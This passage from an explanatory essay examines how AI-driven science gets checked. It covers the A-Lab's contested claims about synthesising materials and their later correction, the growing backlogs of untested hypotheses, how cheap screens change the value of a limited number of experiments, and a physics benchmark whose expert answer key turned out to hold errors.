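| Target | Sign of a regular arrangement | A-Lab's data |
|---|---|---|
| Mg₃NiO₄ | Extra peaks, for example near 21° | No such peaks |
| Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ | A very strong peak at 17.9° | No strong peak there |
| MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ | A peak at 9.3° | The measurement started at 10° |
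| Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ | Only very weak extra peaks | Two known materials explain the pattern |

For the first two targets, the software accepted the predicted crystal even though the data contained evidence against it. For the other two, even perfect software could not have settled the question from the data. Identifying the third would have required data from a wider range of angles, and identifying the fourth would have required a different kind of measurement. The fourth is also a variant of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

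Leeman and colleagues trace many of these errors to positive testing, which means looking only for evidence that supports a hypothesis. A good match between the target and the data is not enough if a known material, or a mixture of several, matches equally well. In the terms used for weak judges, the A-Lab needed a comparator to weigh the new material against known ones, not just a critic to check the fit. Its neural network did choose between the target and known materials, but this helped little when their patterns were nearly the same.

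For their review, Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim their fits are definitive. They also don't argue the predicted crystals are impossible to make. By their count, the A-Lab had correctly made three of its 58 targets (5%), and other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

### The reply and the correction

Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab project, soon conceded that a person could do a better refinement than the software. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also gave further evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients, and said that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

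The formal correction came more than two years after the paper. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues explain that they meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They had originally written that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier synthesis reports. The corrected version, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

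The team also repeated the refinements by hand, and outside reviewers assessed this work. They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. They confirmed 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive. The three counts are therefore:

| | Targets | Made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 58 | 41 (71%) | 41 |
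| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 58 | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| Corrected paper, 2026 | 57 | 36 (63%) | No longer claimed |

The last two rows differ so much partly because they use different definitions of success. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the product is the regular crystal or a partially disordered version of it. Szymanski and colleagues defend this on the grounds that databases of calculated materials contain only regular structures, because the calculations can't represent a position that two elements share. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this view because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. A company that wants a material for its predicted properties has good reason to agree with them.

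Of the products that the A-Lab accepted, 90% were right by the first definition and about 7% were right by the second. A checker's error rate depends on what it is supposed to check. A similar problem arises when a formal proof proves the wrong statement.

The new refinements used the original X-ray data, so they could correct mistakes in the analysis but could not supply missing evidence. Leeman and colleagues report that an independent study by Yamamoto and colleagues went further for one compound, Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, by working out its structure, which was not the predicted one.

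### Untested predictions and wrong verdicts

Most of GNoME's predictions have been neither confirmed nor refuted, because testing is slow. At the A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, trying to make all 380,000 crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable would take about 300 years, or about three years with a hundred such laboratories.

The A-Lab's software accepted products on insufficient evidence, so adding more laboratories with the same software would have multiplied its mistakes. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to check every result by hand, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one.

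The two problems can also have a common cause. The database predicted regular crystals because its calculations left out disorder, and the A-Lab's software then searched the data for those crystals. Similarly, a model that misunderstands a task can repeat its mistake in the tests it writes for its own program.

A failed synthesis is weak evidence that a material can't be made, even when the failure is correctly identified. In the corrected figures, the A-Lab eventually made 63% of its targets, but only 30% of its 353 recipes worked. Someone who tried only one recipe per target would have wrongly dismissed many of them. The team later made two of the 17 failed targets by regrinding the samples and heating them to a higher temperature. For at least three others, the prediction that the material was stable was probably wrong. One calculation had treated a well-known compound, LaMnO₃, as highly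 unstable, which made a competing target look more stable than it was.

Szymanski and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a target's calculated stability and whether the A-Lab made it. The team had already excluded everything that looked clearly unstable, so this doesn't show that such calculations are useless. Similarly, height may not predict success among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall.

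### A growing backlog

Other fields may have similar queues of untested ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

In a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (*AI in Science*, 2026), about 41% of scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain (Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). On average, they estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, though they spent some of that time checking its work, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). AI was less helpful in the laboratory (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research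 but not lab experiments*).

If the respondents are typical, the difference between 41% and 25% is too large to be due to chance, because random error in a sample this size is only about four percentage points on each figure. The survey therefore shows that growing backlogs are common and outnumber shrinking ones. It doesn't show how many hypotheses are waiting or how many deserve a test.

It also can't show that AI caused the growth, or that the growth is bad. Suppose a biologist used to have ten new ideas a year and test five, and now has a hundred and tests ten. Her backlog now grows by 90 ideas a year instead of five, but she also tests twice as many. If she can pick out the better ones too, she will probably discover more. Having no backlog isn't necessarily good either, since it can mean that a scientist has run out of ideas.

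Records of what people do can fill some of these gaps. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. But the records don't show what they checked elsewhere, such as in the laboratory. Of those who also answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though this optimism isn't evidence of actual discoveries.

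### Twenty experiments for a thousand hypotheses

A scientist who has more hypotheses than she can test has to choose among them. Suppose she has 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and can run only 20 experiments. Assume for now that an experiment always shows correctly whether a hypothesis is true.

If she picks 20 hypotheses at random, she will find 0.2 true ones on average, and her chance of finding any is about 18%. Coverage is 100% because the pool contains ten true hypotheses, but she can test only a fiftieth of the pool.

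Now suppose that she first applies a cheap screen, such as a computer calculation or an AI judge, and runs her experiments on 20 hypotheses picked at random from those that pass. Each screen below passes 80% of the true hypotheses, but they differ in how many false ones they pass:

| False hypotheses that pass | True ones in the remaining pool | False ones in the remaining pool | True ones found with 20 experiments |
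|---|---|---|---|
| All (no screen) | 10 | 990 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 8 | 495 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 8 | 99 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 8 | 20 | 5.8 |

The screen that passes 10% of false hypotheses makes the experiments more than seven times as productive and raises the chance of finding at least one true hypothesis to roughly 80%. It would be a poor final test, because about 93% of the hypotheses it passes are false. It also discards two of the ten true hypotheses, and nobody will know which. If she has enough money for 1,000 experiments, she should do without the screen.

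A screen also helps if the experiment itself is unreliable. Suppose the experiment accepts every true hypothesis and 5% of false ones. Without a screen, 20 experiments accept on average 0.2 true hypotheses and about one false one, so only 17% of accepted hypotheses are true. This is the same precision ceiling as for the hard programming problem with equally strict tests. If hypotheses first go through the screen that passes 10% of false ones, the share of accepted hypotheses that are true rises to about 62%.

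That gain depends on the screen's errors being independent of the experiment's. If the false hypotheses that pass the screen are also the ones the experiment wrongly confirms, far fewer than 62% of accepted hypotheses will be true. For example, a screen that ignores disorder in crystals adds little protection if the X-ray analysis ignores it too.

The A-Lab gives some measure of how much choosing experiments carefully can help, though it ranked recipes rather than hypotheses. Its software recorded which ingredients reacted together and what they formed. If a new recipe led to the same intermediate products as an earlier one, the software could predict the rest of the reaction and skip the experiment. This cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%. The software also prioritised reactions that should release more energy in the final step. It found better recipes for nine targets, six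 of which had not formed with the recipes based on the literature.

These figures don't show how much the ranking contributed, because the team did not compare it with trying the same number of recipes in random order. The yields also come from the X-ray analysis that Leeman and colleagues dispute. If the analysis wrongly identifies a recipe's product as the target, the software learns to rank that recipe higher.

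### When the answer key is wrong

The A-Lab's software accepted wrong answers, but a check can also reject correct ones, even when experts have prepared it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert a day or less. The researchers compared AI agents' final answers with the specialists' solutions.

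The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could search the web, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of less than $3. Its score was lower at first, but when the researchers looked into the apparent errors and consulted the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in several of the original solutions. The agent's answer matched the corrected solution in each of these cases.

If four of the 50 solutions in an answer key are wrong, even a perfect solver will score only 92%. Repeated sampling with such a key would make results worse on those four problems, because the system would reject every correct answer and keep sampling until it made the same mistake as the expert.

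As solvers improve, their disagreements with an answer key become better evidence that the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the key's solutions are wrong. If a solver is right half the time, the key is wrong in only about 10% of their disagreements, and rechecking them all would waste a lot of the experts' time. If the solver is right 98% of the time, the figure is about 70%.

But rechecking only the disagreements leaves some errors undetected. If the expert and the agent make the same mistake, perhaps because both relied on the same faulty paper, their answers match and nobody rechecks them. Chandra and colleagues chose problems whose answers are hard to guess, which makes a lucky match unlikely but doesn't rule out a shared mistake.
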